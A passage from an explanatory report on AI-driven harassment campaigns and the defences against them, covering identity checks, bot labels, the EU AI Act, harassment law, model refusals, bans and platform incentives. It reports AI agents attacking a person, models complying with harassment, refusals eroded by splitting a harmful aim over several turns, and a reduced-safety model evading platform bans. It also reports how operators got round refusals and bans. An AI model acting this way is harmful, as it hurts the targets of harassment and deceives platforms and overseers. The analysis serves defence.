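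Limiting each person to one account would still make a large campaign harder. An operator who needed 600 accounts would have to find 600 people, any of whom might reveal the campaign. After a ban, the operator would need another person, not just another phone number. A wrongly banned person couldn't open a new account either, so the platform would have to be much surer of its evidence before banning anyone and let people appeal to a human.

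The check would be least effective against states. The Chinese "cyber special operations" unit had hundreds of staff who could each have passed it, and a government can issue extra identity documents.

### The case for anonymity

Identity checks can endanger targets who rely on a pseudonym. If a platform or its contractor keeps a record linking the account to a name, a hacker can steal it and a court can demand it, as with Wikipedia's records. Reddit calls government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option, but uses it where countries such as Britain and Australia require it.

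Real names also don't prevent harassment. Many accounts in the Italian and French brigade were authentic, and a platform that required real names would expose targets without necessarily restraining attackers.

Measures against bots already burden people who protect their privacy. Mozilla (2026) describes how people who use a VPN or block fingerprinting run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. Mozilla accepts that websites have good reasons to block bots, and proposes anonymous credentials as an alternative.

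With an anonymous credential, an organisation typically checks a person once and issues them a cryptographic token. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid token, but neither the website nor the organisation can connect the visit to the original check. To enforce one account per person, the token can generate a fixed pseudonym for each website, so a person always has the same pseudonym on Reddit and a different one on Bluesky.

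Even this would link accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate on one site. A strict limit would take away the second accounts that some Wikipedia editors keep for safety.

A platform could let people under attack choose to hear only from accounts that have shown a person is present. Other accounts could still post anonymously, but not in the target's replies. This would protect anonymity better than requiring proof from every account, because nobody would have to identify themselves just to use the site. Agents could still get through by using verified accounts that people lend them.

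### Labels for automated accounts

Reddit now puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways. The label shows users that an account is automated, but an operator running fake critics won't apply for one. Still, once permitted bots are labelled, a platform can act against a bot for lacking a label, without first proving that it harassed anyone.

The label applies to accounts rather than text, so a person who pastes in abuse from a chatbot doesn't need one. Slashdot notes that Reddit still lets people use AI to write posts and comments, although a community's moderators may forbid it.

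X has instead tested letting users downvote a reply and give "AI generated" as the reason, according to Social Media Today. The experiments on short posts showed that readers are poor at recognising AI-generated text, and attackers could downvote the target's own replies in bulk. The risk is limited as long as X treats each vote as one user's preference, as Bier described it, and not as evidence about the account.

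### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Ropes & Gray notes that the article also covers synthetic content and deepfakes.

Net Influencer reports that the EU's amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July, did not change the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. Some people had expected it to delay them. The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 50 also requires generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can read, but systems already in use had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to a timeline from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

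All of Article 50 therefore applies now, but it is poorly suited to harassment. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or markets it under their own name. The Act classes those who use a system separately, as deployers, and excludes people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone pursuing a private grudge may therefore owe the target no disclosure. This is less clear if that person builds an agent from free software, since they might then count as its provider.

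The required marks are no more reliable than other watermarks in short replies or in text from open-weight models. A state unit outside the EU is also unlikely to comply with the law. The law's main effect will probably be to make ordinary companies label ordinary bots, which would leave fewer innocent explanations for an unlabelled one.

Article 50 doesn't settle who is responsible for what an agent does to its victim. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so responsibility depends mostly on national law. In England and Wales, for example, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a person who pursues a course of conduct that they know, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. When there is one victim, a course of conduct means conduct on at least two occasions.

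An operator who ordered a campaign of hostile replies would have little defence under such a rule. Liability is harder to establish when the operator gave no order. MJ Rathbun's operator denied commissioning the article attacking Shambaugh, but left the agent running for six days after it appeared. A court might decide that the operator ought to have known what the agent could do next. But a single article might not count as a course of conduct, and the operator is still anonymous, so a victim would first have to find out whom to sue.

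### Do agents refuse to harass people?

An AI model's refusal can stop an attack before the target receives anything. This defence depends on how consistently the model refuses, and the operator can look for another model. The Chinese unit went ahead with its campaign against Sanae Takaichi after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

Tests of harassment over many turns give mixed results. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seldom refused to harass a simulated victim. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) reports on 20 short conversations in which a user wanted help pressuring or manipulating somebody, for instance through repeated contact. The response was harmful in six of them (30%), and in none after the researchers added a safety check designed for this kind of harm.

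Twenty conversations are too few to prove that the check always works. A check that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of no failures in 20 conversations. The check also passed another useful test, in which responses to 20 victims who asked for help remained harmless.

Long conversations may weaken refusals, but the evidence conflicts. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that three AI assistants became much more compliant when a simulated user spread a harmful aim over several turns instead of stating it at once. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on harmful agent tasks and found no such pattern. Four refused more often over many turns and four less often, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points, but this was not a controlled comparison.

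Both results could be right if the problem is a hidden purpose rather than the length of the conversation. A model can refuse an openly harmful task at any stage, but it may not refuse the same task split into pieces, because each piece can look harmless. This matters for pile-ons because many of the replies would look like ordinary rudeness if a company checked them one at a time.

More recent models refuse harmful requests more often, but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of 112 harmful computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of the time. The earlier Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time.

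Anthropic also had simulated users gradually reveal deceptive aims, such as building networks of invented citizens or profiling dissidents. In one kind of case, the model helped write legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and back-dated histories that would have made the accounts look independent. This was a sensible limit, but Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed limits it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted.

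### Why open-weight models limit this defence

Anthropic's tests suggest that safety training keeps its models from running deceptive campaigns they would otherwise be able to carry out. Anthropic told a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training to run a campaign lasting several weeks to discourage people from voting, on simulated social platforms with account bans and rate limits. The model's median score for carrying out the campaign was 29.5 out of 32, up from 24 for Mythos 5. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

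The simulated voters were AI models, so the score is weak evidence of how real people would respond. It is better evidence that such a model can keep many accounts working despite a platform's countermeasures, which a harassment campaign would also need to do. Anthropic does not share the less restricted version. If an open-weight model of similar ability became available, anyone could train it to refuse less, and its maker could neither monitor its use nor ban users.

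Some developers release models that rarely refuse requests. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares models on 166 requests of kinds that models usually refuse, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4, an open-weight model, scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, and GPT-5 scored 11.3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 5.6, while Grok 4, which people could use only through its maker, scored 51.3. How often a model refuses on release therefore depends more on what its developer wanted than on whether its weights are public. Public weights matter after release because nobody can withdraw them.

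### Bans and shared warnings

AI companies can ban customers who misuse their models, but the customers often come back. Anthropic's threat report describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories. Anthropic banned the accounts, expected the person to try again, and built detection around the operation's habits instead of its account names. In a Malaysian case, Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including after it identified an invented dossier as material for defamation, but the customer negotiated milder wording and continued.

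A ban by one company also does little against operators who divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

Platforms can remove fake accounts that their own detectors missed if another company shares what it has found. Anthropic, for example, gave platforms and other partners details of the networks it discovered, including websites and social-media accounts.

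Companies could also warn targets. One set of Iranian accounts had used Claude to build databases that named foreign officials and opposition figures. Anyone warned that they were listed could limit who can reply to them and tell their employer what to expect before the first message arrived. Companies would need to be careful, since a false warning would frighten people for nothing, but they could warn targets without finding every account.

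### Why platforms may hold back

Strict enforcement can make a platform look smaller. If a platform reports 100 million daily users and then removes 3 million bots, its reported audience falls by 3% although no person has left. Extra checks at sign-up would also deter some real people from joining.

Companies that depend on advertising have reason to worry about both. Novaknown reports that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million in revenue last quarter, about 95%. It criticises Reddit for selling "human conversation" while checking that a user is human only when it already suspects a bot. This doesn't prove that Reddit limits its checks to protect revenue, since privacy is also a good reason not to check everyone.

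Bots can also cost a platform money. Advertisers don't want to pay to show ads to bots, and PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, treated Reddit's bots as a threat to the quality of its ads. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that Digg, a competitor, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain its bots. X was testing its downvotes because AI spam was reducing engagement. In July, Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) reported that Reddit's updated systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

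These pressures push platforms to remove bots that annoy everybody. They do much less for one person harassed by ten accounts, because ten accounts hardly affect advertisers and the harassing replies count as activity. Publishing separate totals for verified people, labelled bots and everyone else would at least let platforms remove fake accounts without appearing to lose customers. Platforms could also stop charging for protection. When X first offered the wider reply circle that Bier presented as the only effective countermeasure, targets without the most expensive subscription could use only cruder limits.
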